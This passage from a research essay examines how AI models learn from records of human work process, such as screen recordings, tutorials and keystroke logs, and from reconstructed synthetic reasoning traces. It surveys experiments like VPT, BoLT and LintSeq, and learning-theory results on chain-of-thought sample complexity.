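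Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, did this at OpenAI for the video game Minecraft. They began by paying contractors to play while software recorded the screen, keyboard and mouse. On 1,962 hours of this play, they trained an inverse dynamics model to name the action at each moment of a clip. They then gathered about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video from the web and filtered out clips with logos, the player's face or the wrong game mode, which left about 70,000 hours. The inverse dynamics model labeled all of it. Finally, they trained a policy on the labeled video by behavioral cloning:

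$$\min_\theta \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad a_t \sim p_{\mathrm{IDM}}(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_T)$$

Here $o_t$ is the video frame at time $t$, and $T$ is the length of the clip. The policy $\pi_\theta$ receives only the frames up to the present, as a player would, while the inverse dynamics model $p_{\mathrm{IDM}}$ also receives the later frames, which makes its task much easier. It can identify a jump from frames that show the player in the air a moment later, whereas the policy has to infer that the player intends to jump. Baker and colleagues found that the inverse dynamics model needed about a hundredth as much data as a cloning model trained on the same recordings.

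The inverse dynamics model identified keypresses with 90.6% accuracy on contractors' play that it had not trained on. The policy trained on its labels learned to chop down trees, turn the logs into planks and build a crafting table, the last of which takes a proficient player about 970 consecutive actions. However, it averaged 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. Imitation alone did not teach the policy to make diamond tools, which take a proficient player more than 20 minutes, but further training with rewards did.

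*VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has since applied the method to ordinary computer work, extracting 1.52 million steps from 39,000 YouTube tutorials. Its system finds the moments when someone clicks, types or scrolls, then works out where the click landed or what the person typed. GPT-5 writes a short thought to precede each action, based on the screen before and after the action and on what the presenter says within about a minute of it. These thoughts are reconstructed with knowledge of what happened next.

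Training on the tutorials raised the share of correct steps from 64.1% to 69.3% on AgentNetBench, a test that uses recorded tasks. On OSWorld-Verified, where the model has to complete whole tasks on a live desktop, the success rate rose from 9.3% to 15.8%, though part of that increase seems to come from extra computation during the test.

The largest effort is Standard Intelligence's FDM-1. *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes how the company trained an inverse dynamics model on 40,000 hours of contractors' recordings, then used it to label the actions in 11 million hours of screen video. The inverse dynamics model uses frames from much later in a video because some actions have no visible effect at first. Copying a passage, for instance, usually changes nothing on the screen until the person pastes it.

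The company also compared training on inferred labels with training on the contractors' real ones. The inferred labels gave better results for mouse movement and operating on-screen controls, but typing improved more slowly, which the company attributes to errors in the labels. These were internal tests, and training on the contractors' data stopped earlier because there was less of it.

Some actions don't show up in a screen recording. p(doom)'s *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts* outputs only the actions that can be inferred from the frames. If a programmer tries a shortcut and nothing happens on screen, no labeler can recover the attempt from the video.

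Videos of people are also hard to use for training robots, because a robot has a different body. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) converts a video of a person into a synthetic video of a robot doing the same task, and an inverse dynamics model then infers the robot's actions. The model estimated the wrist's position less accurately than hand tracking did, so the researchers replaced those estimates and kept only the ones for the finger joints.

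Induction Labs trained its model Photon-1 mostly without action labels. According to gmagazine, the company first trained the model to predict upcoming frames in about 18 years' worth of screen recordings, then taught it to act using fewer than 35,000 computer-use trajectories and further training by reward. Photon-1 beat a small Google model on Induction Labs' own benchmark, which the company has not released.

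### Recording thoughts

Psychologists have long used think-aloud protocols to study how people reason. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, described when researchers can rely on these reports. They argued that people can voice thoughts already in short-term memory without changing their thinking, although putting images or feelings into words may slow them down. They also argued that asking people to explain themselves does change their thinking, because it makes them attend to things they would otherwise have ignored. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, combined 94 studies and found support for this distinction. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance, while explaining tended to improve it.

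The narration in a tutorial and the steps in a worked math solution are explanations for an audience, so by Ericsson and Simon's standard they are poor evidence of how the person would have thought when working alone.

Explanations can also be wrong. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The share of shoppers who chose each pair rose from left to right, at 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%, so position had a strong effect. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and almost all denied its influence when asked directly. In another experiment, people who had memorized the word pair "ocean–moon" were about twice as likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. They explained, for example, that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

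Ericsson and Simon replied that such studies, which ask people afterwards about causes they may never have noticed, do not discredit reports of thoughts as they occur. This seems a fair defense, and Nisbett and Wilson themselves accepted that people know much of what they are thinking about. But it also means a think-aloud record may not show what caused a thought. If the programmer writing the calculator said "I forgot the import" the moment she realized it, the recording would show when the thought came but not what prompted it. A model trained on people's explanations would learn to give the reasons people give, which may not be what caused their behavior. Similar doubts apply to the reasoning traces of models.

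Few collections of think-aloud recordings are large enough for training. In 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, tried to buy similar data through its Visible Thoughts Project. It asked for stories in the style of a text adventure game, along with the thoughts behind each step of the story. MIRI hoped that a model trained on them would produce thoughts that people could read and check. It offered $20,000 for each of the first ten stories of about a thousand steps, and another $1 million to anyone who could produce such data at scale. Because people would have written these thoughts down for a buyer, the data would have been closer to worked solutions than to recordings of someone thinking.

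### Cost and scale

Process data, like web text, is cheap for AI companies when people produced it for other reasons. Google's logs, pull requests and tutorials came from work that people were doing anyway, while Standard Intelligence needed the equivalent of about 20 years of full-time work from contractors. Platformer recalls that Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's superintelligence team, said in 2024 that no pool of valuable data for training agents was "just sitting around anywhere". The roughly 300 million pull requests that *daVinci-Dev* counts are a partial exception to his claim.

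Even the largest collections of recorded human work are small compared with the data used to train language models. Inclusion AI, for example, trained Ling-flash-2.0 on 20 trillion tokens, according to gmagazine.

| Process data | Tokens | How many times larger Ling-flash-2.0's data was |
|---|---|---|
| Screen video for Photon-1 | 552 billion | 36 |
| Pull requests in daVinci-Dev | 68.6 billion | 290 |
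| Tutorials in VideoAgentTrek | 26 billion | 770 |

The gap is larger than these figures show, because most of the tokens in a video represent images of the screen rather than human actions. The tutorials contain only about one action per 17,000 tokens.

### The record as an artifact

A process record is also an artifact. Work produces a log or a video just as it produces a finished file, and many different trajectories can produce the same record. The distinction between artifact error and route error therefore applies to records too. A learner that matches the records perfectly may still differ from people in whatever the records leave out, such as the failed fixes missing from Google's build-repair examples, although a more detailed record leaves less room for such differences.

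People also shape many of these records for an audience. Developers tidy their commits before colleagues see them, and presenters can cut their mistakes from tutorial videos. A model trained on such records learns a process that is often neater than the one people actually followed.

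## Can a missing process be reconstructed from the finished product?

Once work is finished, it is too late to record how people did it. Some researchers therefore use a program, usually a language model, to reconstruct the process as a synthetic trajectory, a series of plausible steps that leads to the real artifact. Models often improve when they train on such trajectories, but that alone doesn't show that the trajectories resemble what people did.

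### Text as the result of hidden thoughts

Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat a text $X$ as the compressed result of thoughts $Z$ that its author had but did not write down. Ordinary training fits $p(X)$, the probability of the text. Ruan and colleagues instead fit the probability of the thoughts and the text together:

$$p(Z, X) = p(Z)\,p(X \mid Z)$$

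Adding this up over all possible thoughts gives $p(X)$ again, so the new target includes the old one. The hope is that the two factors are easier to learn than $p(X)$ itself. One example asks for the greater of two consecutive perfect squares that differ by 35. If a web page gives only the answer, 324, a model has to either do all the algebra before its next word or memorize the number. With thoughts in between, it can write steps that are each easy to predict from the one before: $(n+1)^2 - n^2 = 2n + 1$, so $n$ is 17, and $18^2 = 324$.

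Nobody recorded $Z$, and the texts alone do not determine the route error, so choosing one $Z$ over another requires another source of information. Ruan and colleagues use a language model for this, since it has been trained on enough written reasoning to produce thoughts that sound plausible.

### Writing thoughts for web pages

The method first splits each page into chunks of 1 to 20 sentences, averaging about eight. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, reads each chunk along with the three before it and writes down the background knowledge and reasoning that the chunk leaves out. For example, where one page has an instruction to center the data before a statistical procedure, the model adds an explanation of how uncentered data would distort the result.

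A second model, the student, then trains on each chunk and its thought, with a coin flip deciding which comes first. If the thought comes first, the student learns $p(Z, X)$, generating the thought and then the text. If the chunk comes first, it learns $q(Z \mid X)$, inferring the thought from the text. Special markers indicate the order, so a single model learns both tasks by ordinary next-token prediction.

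The student was TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and the texts were 480 million tokens of mathematical web pages. Each version of the student had a budget of 8 billion training tokens, so most versions went through their material several times. Ruan and colleagues tested them on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on the easier GSM8K:

| Training data | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
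| Original pages, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| New pages throughout, no repetition | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Paraphrases by GPT-4o-mini | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| Paraphrases with added reasoning steps | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Pages mixed with thoughts about other pages | 22.4% | 20.2% |
| Pages with their own thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

The model trained on pages with thoughts outperformed even the one trained on nearly 17 times as much human text. But the rise from 5.7% to 25.4% overstates what reconstruction adds, because GPT-4o-mini, which generated the thoughts, had learned a great deal of mathematics that the 480 million tokens don't contain. The paraphrases with reasoning steps are a fairer comparison, since GPT-4o-mini also generated those, in a similar quantity. Training on the thoughts scored 6 points higher than training on these paraphrases on MATH and 12.5 points higher on GSM8K.

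In the fifth row, the student trained on the same thoughts paired with randomly chosen text. Ruan and colleagues conclude that the gains come mainly from modelling each thought together with its text. The GSM8K results partly support this, since the correct pairing added 13 points. On MATH, it added only 3 of the nearly 20 points gained. Most of that improvement apparently came from training on a lot of GPT-4o-mini's reasoning, regardless of which text it accompanied.

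The thoughts also changed how the student answered test questions. It had learned to reason between special markers before continuing a text, and it did the same before answering a question. When Ruan and colleagues made it reason in ordinary text instead, its MATH score fell to 20.3%, about the same as that of the model trained on paraphrases.

### A model that writes its own thoughts

A student that depends on GPT-4o-mini for its thoughts is limited by how good those thoughts are. Ruan and colleagues therefore also tried a procedure called BoLT, in which the student supplies its own. It starts with a small set of GPT-4o-mini's thoughts, covering 240 million tokens of text, from which it learns the format. It then proposes four thoughts $Z_1, \dots, Z_4$ for each chunk of a larger collection, and each proposal receives a weight:

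$$w_k = \frac{p(Z_k, X)}{q(Z_k \mid X)}$$

The numerator is large when a thought is plausible and makes the chunk likely. The denominator corrects for how often the student proposes the thought, since thoughts it proposes often will appear more often among the candidates. Suppose thought A has a joint probability of 0.006 with the chunk and the student proposes it 30% of the time, while thought B has a joint probability of 0.004 and the student proposes it 5% of the time. Their weights are 0.02 and 0.08. The procedure draws one thought at random in proportion to the weights, so with only these two candidates it would keep B 80% of the time. A fresh copy of the original model then trains on the text with the chosen thoughts, and the cycle repeats with that copy as the student.

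The weights also show how good the proposals are. If the student proposed thoughts exactly as often as its own joint model implies, every weight would equal $p(X)$. Otherwise, with $K$ proposals, they give a lower bound:

$$\log p(X) \ge \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\right]$$

As $K$ grows, the bound gets tighter and the chosen thoughts get closer to $p(Z \mid X)$. However, $p$ is the student's distribution, so even with unlimited samples, the procedure would find the thoughts that are most probable under the student given the text, and these could still differ from the author's.

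MATH accuracy rose over three rounds of this cycle, and over a fourth when the models were first trained on MATH's training problems. The resulting models outperformed models trained on the raw pages for either the same number of passes or the same total number of tokens. Choosing from eight proposals worked better than choosing from four or two, or using just one. On GSM8K, accuracy without that extra training fell from round to round but stayed above that of the models trained on raw pages. Ruan and colleagues suspect that training on so much mathematical text had weakened the models' ability to handle ordinary language, which word problems require.

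GPT-4o-mini contributed only the starting set, so its contribution can't account for the improvement from earlier rounds to later ones. That improvement is better evidence for the method than the large jump in the first experiment, although it comes from one small model and mostly mathematical text.

### Simulated histories of software

Zeng and colleagues applied the idea to entire software projects. They took about 300,000 GitHub repositories and had a language model, Qwen3-30B, simulate how a team might have written each one. The simulation begins with a description of what the project should do and a plan for the order of the files. For each file, a simulated developer makes a smaller plan, reads the other files it needs and writes the code.

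To keep the simulation close to the real project, Zeng and colleagues gave the model the project's folder structure, a map of which files import which, and the functions and classes in each file. They then corrected the output by inserting the file's real contents wherever a simulated developer reads a file, and the real code wherever one writes a file. Only the task description, plans and thoughts remain invented.

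The drawback of this correction is that every file appears in its final form as soon as someone writes it, so the code never contains a mistake to fix. A history of the calculator made this way could not include the missing import line. The method therefore restores little of the debugging that finished code doesn't show.

They then searched for better thoughts. For each thought $z$, a model wrote two alternatives, and an alternative replaced the original if it made the real code $x$ easier to predict. After three rounds, the thoughts should come closer to

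$$z^* = \arg\max_z \log p(x \mid z)$$

This target has a weakness that the BoLT weights avoid. A thought that recited the file would score extremely well, because the code would then be easy to copy. BoLT also counts the probability of the thought itself, so reciting the text only moves the difficulty from $X$ to $Z$. The search lengthened the simulated developers' thinking from an average of about 900 tokens to 2,300. Some of the added text may be useful explanation and some may be code restated in prose, and the predictability of the code can't distinguish the two.

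To measure the benefit, Zeng and colleagues continued the training of Llama-3-8B for 20 billion tokens in three versions. The versions differed in only 12% of the data, which held either raw code, simulated histories or histories after the search:

| Test | Raw code | Histories | Histories after search |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | 34.8 | 36.6 | 37.2 |
| LongCodeBench (questions about long code) | 34.2 | 34.5 | 36.5 |
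| MATH | 2.2 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| GSM8K | 61.9 | 61.9 | 61.0 |
| APTBench (skills for agents), overall | 29.0 | 30.1 | 29.7 |

The gains are small. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the rise from 34.8 to 37.2 is four more solved problems. On APTBench, the overall result was slightly worse with searched histories than with unsearched ones. Scores for planning how to fix a reported bug rose from 37.0 with raw code to 40.7 with histories. But scores for planning open-ended research fell from 16.1 to 13.4, and to 10.4 after the search, even though every history contains plans.

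Giving each version the same number of tokens keeps the histories from doing better just because they are longer. An average history has about 12,100 tokens and the code it comes from about 4,900, so the model trained on histories got about two-fifths as many projects. The comparison may still favor histories, because the raw-code model would have had to train on some projects twice. By these averages, the 300,000 projects contain about 1.5 billion tokens of code, while the 12% share had room for 2.4 billion.

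### Edits without a language model

An older method, LintSeq, reconstructs the writing process without a language model. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2024) introduced it in *Training Language Models on Synthetic Edit Sequences Improves Code Synthesis*. It uses a linter, a tool that checks code for errors without running it. LintSeq starts from a finished program and deletes a random line. If the linter reports new errors, LintSeq deletes the lines responsible and checks again until no new errors remain. It repeats the whole procedure until no lines are left, then reverses the sequence to get a series of insertions that builds the program from an empty file.

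In the calculator's main.py, deleting the import line leaves "add" undefined, so the print line has to go too. Deleting the print line first only leaves an unused import, which isn't an error. LintSeq reverses these deletions to create a history, so the import line appears either before the print line or together with it. The real programmer typed the print line first, an order LintSeq can never produce. Its histories also contain no deletions, so a model that learned only from them would never remove anything.

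Piterbarg and colleagues made five such histories for each of about 89,000 short Python programs. They then fine-tuned pairs of models for the same number of steps, one on the finished programs and the other on the histories. Their smallest model, with 150 million parameters, solved 12.8% of HumanEval problems on the first try when trained on the histories, compared with 9.1% when trained on the finished programs. Among models with 2.6 to 14 billion parameters, training on the histories raised scores by an average of 2.3 points on HumanEval and 4.3 on MBPP, another set of short programming problems. The advantage grew when the models had many tries at each problem, because the models trained on histories produced more varied programs.

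Piterbarg and colleagues also made edit histories by deleting random lines without consulting the linter. Models trained on those histories solved about 30% fewer HumanEval problems than models trained on LintSeq's. The steps evidently have to reflect how the parts of a program depend on one another.

Both models in each pair learned from the same programs, which language models had written. The histories added no outside knowledge except the linter's rules, so a more knowledgeable teacher can't explain the difference between the models. Resemblance to human work can't explain it either, because nobody wrote these programs in the order that LintSeq generated. A reconstructed process can evidently help a model even if it doesn't match how the program was written.

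### Thoughts and longer documents

In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) tested whether reconstructed thoughts help a model predict ordinary human text, rather than solve math or coding problems. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens of web pages and used a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, to generate 32 additional texts for each page. They measured the trained model's loss on other web pages, with no synthetic text in the test.

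In one version, the additional texts were paraphrases shuffled among the other documents. This gave the same loss as training on an estimated 1.48 times as much real text. In another, Kim and colleagues joined all the paraphrases of a page into one long document, or "megadoc", with the original at the end, and the estimate rose to 1.64. In the last, they cut the page into 33 pieces and inserted a thought at each cut to explain how the next part followed from what came before, which gave the highest estimate, 1.80.

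Joining the paraphrases thus achieved half of the thoughts' advantage over shuffled paraphrases, without reconstructing anyone's thinking. Part of the benefit of inserted thoughts seems to come from keeping related material together. With both kinds of long document, the model could also train for about five times as many steps before overfitting. When Kim and colleagues used the training settings that suited shuffled paraphrases, the long documents still did better, but their advantage no longer grew with the number of additional texts.

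However, Kim and colleagues note that Ruan and colleagues found no comparable improvement in loss on mathematical web pages, so inserted thoughts may help prediction only for some kinds of text or in some training settings.

### How much comes from the teacher?

Whenever a teacher model writes thoughts for a student model, the student's gains could come from the teacher's knowledge and have little to do with the hidden process. Kim and colleagues worry about this more for inserted thoughts than for paraphrases, because a thought can add facts and arguments that the page lacks.

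The most direct control is to give the same teacher model a different task, as Ruan and colleagues did with paraphrases. Zeng and colleagues compared their reconstructed histories only with raw code, so some or all of their gains could come from Qwen3-30B's knowledge of programming. A suitable control would train on the same model's explanations of the finished code, without any attempt to show how someone wrote it.

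Another approach is to narrow the gap between teacher and student. If only the teacher's superior knowledge mattered, a stronger student should gain less. Kim and colleagues found that a student five times larger gained more, but it was still much weaker than its teacher, so the result reduces the concern without removing it. *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts* (2025) brought the two closer by using the instruction-tuned version of Gemma2-9B to write thoughts for training the base version. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, report that this improved results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with about 150 million tokens of training. But the instruction-tuned version had received extra training, and its thoughts could pass on what it learned there.

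Smaller teachers sometimes produce better students. When Wang and colleagues replaced a 7-billion-parameter teacher with one of 1.5 billion, the student improved on six of eight tests. But both teachers had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, so the smaller one provided reasoning it could not have developed alone. Wang and colleagues also found that some students outscored their teacher, but this result needs the same caution because those students later trained directly on R1's reasoning.

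Any improvement might come from the extra computation the student spends on a page with added thoughts, whatever those thoughts contain. Ruan and colleagues addressed this by training a version on raw pages for as many tokens as the BoLT models, and Zeng and colleagues by using equal token budgets. Neither comparison includes the computation used to write the thoughts. Wang and colleagues used roughly 20,000 hours of A100 GPU time to generate enough data for 100 billion tokens of training. That can be worthwhile when human text is scarce, but training on the finished text doesn't require it.

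Wang and colleagues' main experiment also raises doubts about whether the thoughts need to be the author's. They asked a model to simulate an expert analyzing each document, then put the analysis after the document. The analysis represents a reader's thinking, and it comes too late to help the model being trained predict the document's text. Yet an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens scored 50.1% on GSM8K with the added analyses and 19.2% without them, even though the model without them was trained on about three times as many documents.

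### Three versions of the same author

The largest of these reconstructions covers 1.8 million scientific papers. In *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the text of each section and had a model add a request to write the paper, an overall plan, and deliberation before each section. The abstract comes last, after a review of the finished paper. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of these reconstructions, mixed with 20 billion tokens of general web text. For the control, they replaced the reconstructions with the same number of tokens of plain papers.

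After the same fine-tuning, the control averaged 52.1 out of 100 on four tests of writing. The models that learned from reconstructions averaged between 53.5 and 54.3, depending on which model had written the deliberation. Other language models scored the writing, and nobody has checked whether human readers would agree. Xu and colleagues, like Zeng and colleagues, did not include a control in which the teacher writes something other than a process.

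They did, however, run the reconstruction with teachers of 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters and compare the results on 10,000 of the papers. The smallest teacher used words like "imagine". The middle one wrote "okay" about nine times as often as the largest, which used "however" and "ultimately" more often. Since the papers were the same each time, these differences come from the teachers rather than the scientists.

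The teachers also had hindsight. Before writing the deliberation for a section, they read that section and summaries of all the others, including later ones. A scientist planning an experiment doesn't know how it will turn out, but the scientist in the reconstruction already knows the result and is preparing to report it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the authors' actual deliberation "remains unknown".

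*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) inserts thoughts into training texts, then uses reinforcement learning to make the thoughts more useful, with another model as the judge. This moves further from the author's own thinking, because it rewards thoughts for helping the model, whether or not any writer had them.

Researchers could test how accurate a reconstruction is by comparing it with a record of the real work. For example, they could give a model the five finished papers from Le and colleagues' keystroke study, have it reconstruct how the students wrote them, and compare the result with the logs. A method that copies each finished section into place would leave out every word the students deleted.

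## Does seeing the process reduce the number of examples needed?

Experiments with reconstructed thoughts can't easily separate the value of seeing the steps from the value of a knowledgeable teacher. Learning theorists avoid this problem by using mathematical models, in which they choose the process and how much of it the learner sees. They have proved that a learner that sees every step can need far fewer examples than one that sees only results. But the proofs rest on strict assumptions, and in several of the best-studied cases, seeing the steps reduces computing time more than it reduces the number of examples needed.

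### One rule applied many times

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the model that most of this work uses. In this model, an expert has a fixed rule $f$ that reads a string of tokens and produces the next token. The expert starts with a question and, for $T$ steps, applies $f$ to the string and adds the new token to the end. The $T$ new tokens form a reasoning trace, and the last one is the answer. In most of the theorems, each token is 0 or 1, so the answer is yes or no.

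The learner is given a class of possible rules that includes $f$, but is not told which one is $f$. It trains on questions paired with either answers (artifact imitation) or whole traces (process imitation). In both cases it is tested on answering new questions, so the trace matters only if it helps the learner find the right answers.

In this model, the sample complexity is the smallest number of examples that brings the learner's error rate down to $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, whichever rule in the class is the true one and however often each question comes up. For ordinary yes-or-no problems it depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class. This is the largest number of questions for which the class contains a rule to match every possible combination of answers. Suppose that each rule in a class answers yes to all numbers above some cutoff. For any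 single number, some rules answer yes and others no. But for two numbers, no rule answers yes to the smaller and no to the larger, so the VC dimension is 1. For a class of dimension $d$, the sample complexity is, up to a constant factor,

$$\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

A high dimension makes learning slow because the answers to some questions then reveal nothing about the answers to others.

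### Ten steps and a thousand steps

*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) describes a class of rules for which seeing the trace greatly reduces the number of examples needed. Each rule has its own infinite secret string of bits. If the text so far matches the beginning of that string, the rule adds the string's next bit. Otherwise it adds 0.

For a single step, this class has a VC dimension of only 1. If one question is the beginning of another, a rule that answers 1 to the longer question must have a secret string that starts with that question, which determines the rule's answer to the shorter one. If neither question is the beginning of the other, no rule can answer 1 to both.

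For example, suppose the secret string starts with $T$ zeros, followed by the results of $T$ coin flips. Each question is a row of between 1 and $T$ zeros, with every length equally likely. If $T$ is 10 and the question is three zeros, the trace consists of seven more zeros and the first three flips, and the answer is the third flip. A learner that sees the trace learns all three flips from this example, while one that sees only the answer learns just the third.

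Both learners have to guess any flip they haven't seen. After $m$ examples, the average error rate of the learner that sees only answers is $\frac{1}{2}(1 - 1/T)^m$, because each example has a 1 in $T$ chance of revealing the flip it will need. The learner that sees traces has to guess only when the new question is longer than every question in its training data, so its average error rate is at most $\frac{1}{2(m+1)}$. To reach an average error rate of 10%, they need the following numbers of examples:

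| What the learner sees | $T = 10$ | $T = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 16 | 1,609 |
| Whole traces | 4 | 4 |

Hanneke and colleagues prove that the VC dimension of the answers-only problem for this class is exactly $T$, although the dimension for a single step is 1.

### Why the length can stop mattering

Joshi and colleagues prove that the VC dimension of the answers-only problem is at most proportional to $dT$, so linear growth in $T$ is the worst case. They also construct classes that come close to this limit. For any learner given fewer than $dT/2$ examples, some rule in such a class leads to an error rate of at least 25% with probability at least 80%.

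The proof of the upper bound counts the ways the rules in a class can behave. On $n$ inputs, a class of dimension $d$ has at most about $n^d$ behaviors, and the number of examples a learner needs grows with the logarithm of that count. A learner that sees only answers has to allow for every trace that might have led to each answer, up to $2^T$ of them, and the logarithm of $(2^T)^d$ is proportional to $dT$. A learner that sees the traces has to consider only the $mT$ partial texts that occurred in its $m$ examples. The logarithm of $(mT)^d$ is $d \log m + d \log T$, so Joshi and colleagues obtained a bound for this learner that grows with $\log T$.

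Hanneke and colleagues showed that a learner can avoid even the $\log T$. Their learner splits each trace into $T$ single-step examples and finds a small group of rules whose majority vote gets every step right. Each rule depends on only a few of the original traces, so a small part of the training data is enough to rebuild the whole predictor. If a predictor built from a few traces also gets all the others right, it probably hasn't just memorized them, and it should do well on new questions too. The number of traces needed to rebuild it doesn't depend on their length, but it does depend on a second measure of the class's complexity, which can be exponentially larger than $d$.

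Three months later, *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Li, 2026) removed this extra factor, showing that learning to reproduce an entire trace takes no more examples, up to a constant factor, than learning to predict a single token. Its method is far too slow to run in practice, but *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) achieves the same rate for yes-or-no tokens with a simple method. The simple method trains several predictors on random resamples of the traces and takes a majority vote on each token. On most traces, the majority is right at every step, even though different predictors may be wrong at different steps.

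A single predictor has to get every step right by itself, and Li proves that for some classes it can still need $\log T$ times as much data. An ordinary language model is a single predictor, so this weaker guarantee is probably more relevant. The penalty is small, since going from 10 steps to 1,000 only triples $\log T$.

These results also require the expert to use the same rule at every step. If each step had its own rule, the learner would have $T$ rules to learn. Joshi and colleagues point out that the data it needs would then grow in proportion to $T$, even with the traces visible.

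### How much do answers alone cost?

Hanneke and colleagues prove that, without the trace, the number of examples needed can grow with $T$ at almost any rate between constant and linear. They get different intermediate rates by changing the spacing of the secret bits. Suppose the coin flips occur only at positions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, counted from an unknown starting point, and every other bit is 0. Any $T$ consecutive positions then contain at most $\sqrt{T}$ flips. The VC dimension of the answers-only problem is 3 for 10 steps and 31 for 1,000.

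They also prove that no measure like the VC dimension can both identify the classes where the number of examples needed grows slower than linearly and bound that growth. The amount of data a trace saves therefore depends on the task, and there is no general formula for it.

If the class is a finite list of rules, the number of answers needed doesn't depend on the number of steps. With $|\mathcal{F}|$ rules on the list, $(\ln|\mathcal{F}| + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ answers are enough. For a list of 1,000 rules, 100 answers bring the error rate down to 10% with 95% confidence, whether the rule runs for ten steps or a million.

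The programs of a given length form a finite list, so in principle a learner could find a program from a number of answers proportional to the program's length, however long the program takes to run. Joshi and colleagues describe this as a dream of machine learning that fails because there is no computationally practical way to search through all the programs.

### What makes a trace informative

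The value of a trace depends on what its steps reveal as well as on how many there are. In their earlier paper *CoT Information*, Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025) measured what the steps reveal by how well a trace exposes rules that are wrong but usually give the right answer.

A learner might have to work out which years are leap years. The correct rule is that a year must be divisible by 4, but a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. A tempting but wrong rule requires only divisibility by 4. The two rules give different answers for 3 years in every 400, such as 1900. If the learner sees only answers for years chosen at random, it needs 398 of them for a 95% chance of seeing one that exposes the wrong rule.

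Suppose the trace lists each check until the answer is settled. For a year divisible by 4, the wrong rule stops after one check, while the correct rule also checks divisibility by 100. The traces therefore differ for a quarter of all years, and 11 examples are enough for the same 95% chance.

Altabaa and colleagues define the information that separates two rules $h_1$ and $h_2$ as

$$I(h_1, h_2) = -\ln \Pr[\text{same trace and same answer}]$$

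In this example it is $-\ln 0.75$, or about 0.288. With answers alone, the corresponding figure is $-\ln(397/400)$, or about 0.0075. One example with a trace is therefore worth about 38 examples without one.

A trace that only repeated the year would not help, because both rules would produce it and the information would stay at 0.0075. If the trace stated the full rule, one example would be enough. A long trace can be less informative than a short one if most of it would be the same under any rule.

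For a finite class $\mathcal{H}$, let $I(\varepsilon)$ be the smallest amount of information that separates the true rule from any rule with an error rate above $\varepsilon$. The learner then needs at most

$$\frac{\ln|\mathcal{H}| + \ln(1/\delta)}{I(\varepsilon)}$$

examples. $I(\varepsilon)$ is never smaller than $\varepsilon$, so as long as the true rule is in the class, traces cannot make this guarantee worse.

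In simulations, the number of answers a trace was worth varied widely between tasks. One task used finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time, move from state to state, and then accept or reject the string. The trace listed the states the machine passed through. For strings of ten symbols, the theory predicted that one trace would be worth about 600 answers, and the measured saving was of similar magnitude. In another task, each new bit was a weighted vote of the previous eight, and a trace was worth only five or six answers.

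Altabaa and colleagues also tried cutting the automaton's traces short. The first few states provided most of the benefit, so an incomplete record may still be valuable. However, those traces were accurate up to the point where they stopped, while human records have gaps throughout.

### Enough data, but too much computation

Sometimes the answers contain all the information a learner needs, but the learner can't extract it in a reasonable time. The standard example is parity, where the input is a string of bits and the answer is whether the number of ones in a secret subset of positions is odd or even.

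With 32 bits and a secret subset of 16, there are about 601 million possible subsets. Each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong ones, so 40 examples almost always leave only the right one. A computer can find it quickly by Gaussian elimination, which treats each example as an equation and solves them together. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) notes that the number of examples this method needs grows only in proportion to the number of bits.

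Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, making small adjustments that reduce their error. In parity, a guess that gets 15 of the 16 positions right agrees with the true answer on exactly half of all inputs, the same as a guess that gets none right, so the error gives the network almost no indication of which way to adjust.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, added partial results to the training data. For a subset of 16 positions, these are the parities of eight pairs, then of four groups of four, then of two groups of eight. Each partial result combines only two earlier values. There are just 496 possible pairs among 32 bits, and a network can find the right pair without first identifying any of the other 14 positions.

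Wies and colleagues proved that the number of training updates a simple recurrent network needs grows polynomially with the number of bits if it is given these partial results, and exponentially if it isn't. They then tested a transformer the size of BERT-base, a language model from 2018. It learned 32-bit parity easily with the partial results, but without them it had learned nothing after more than two million training steps.

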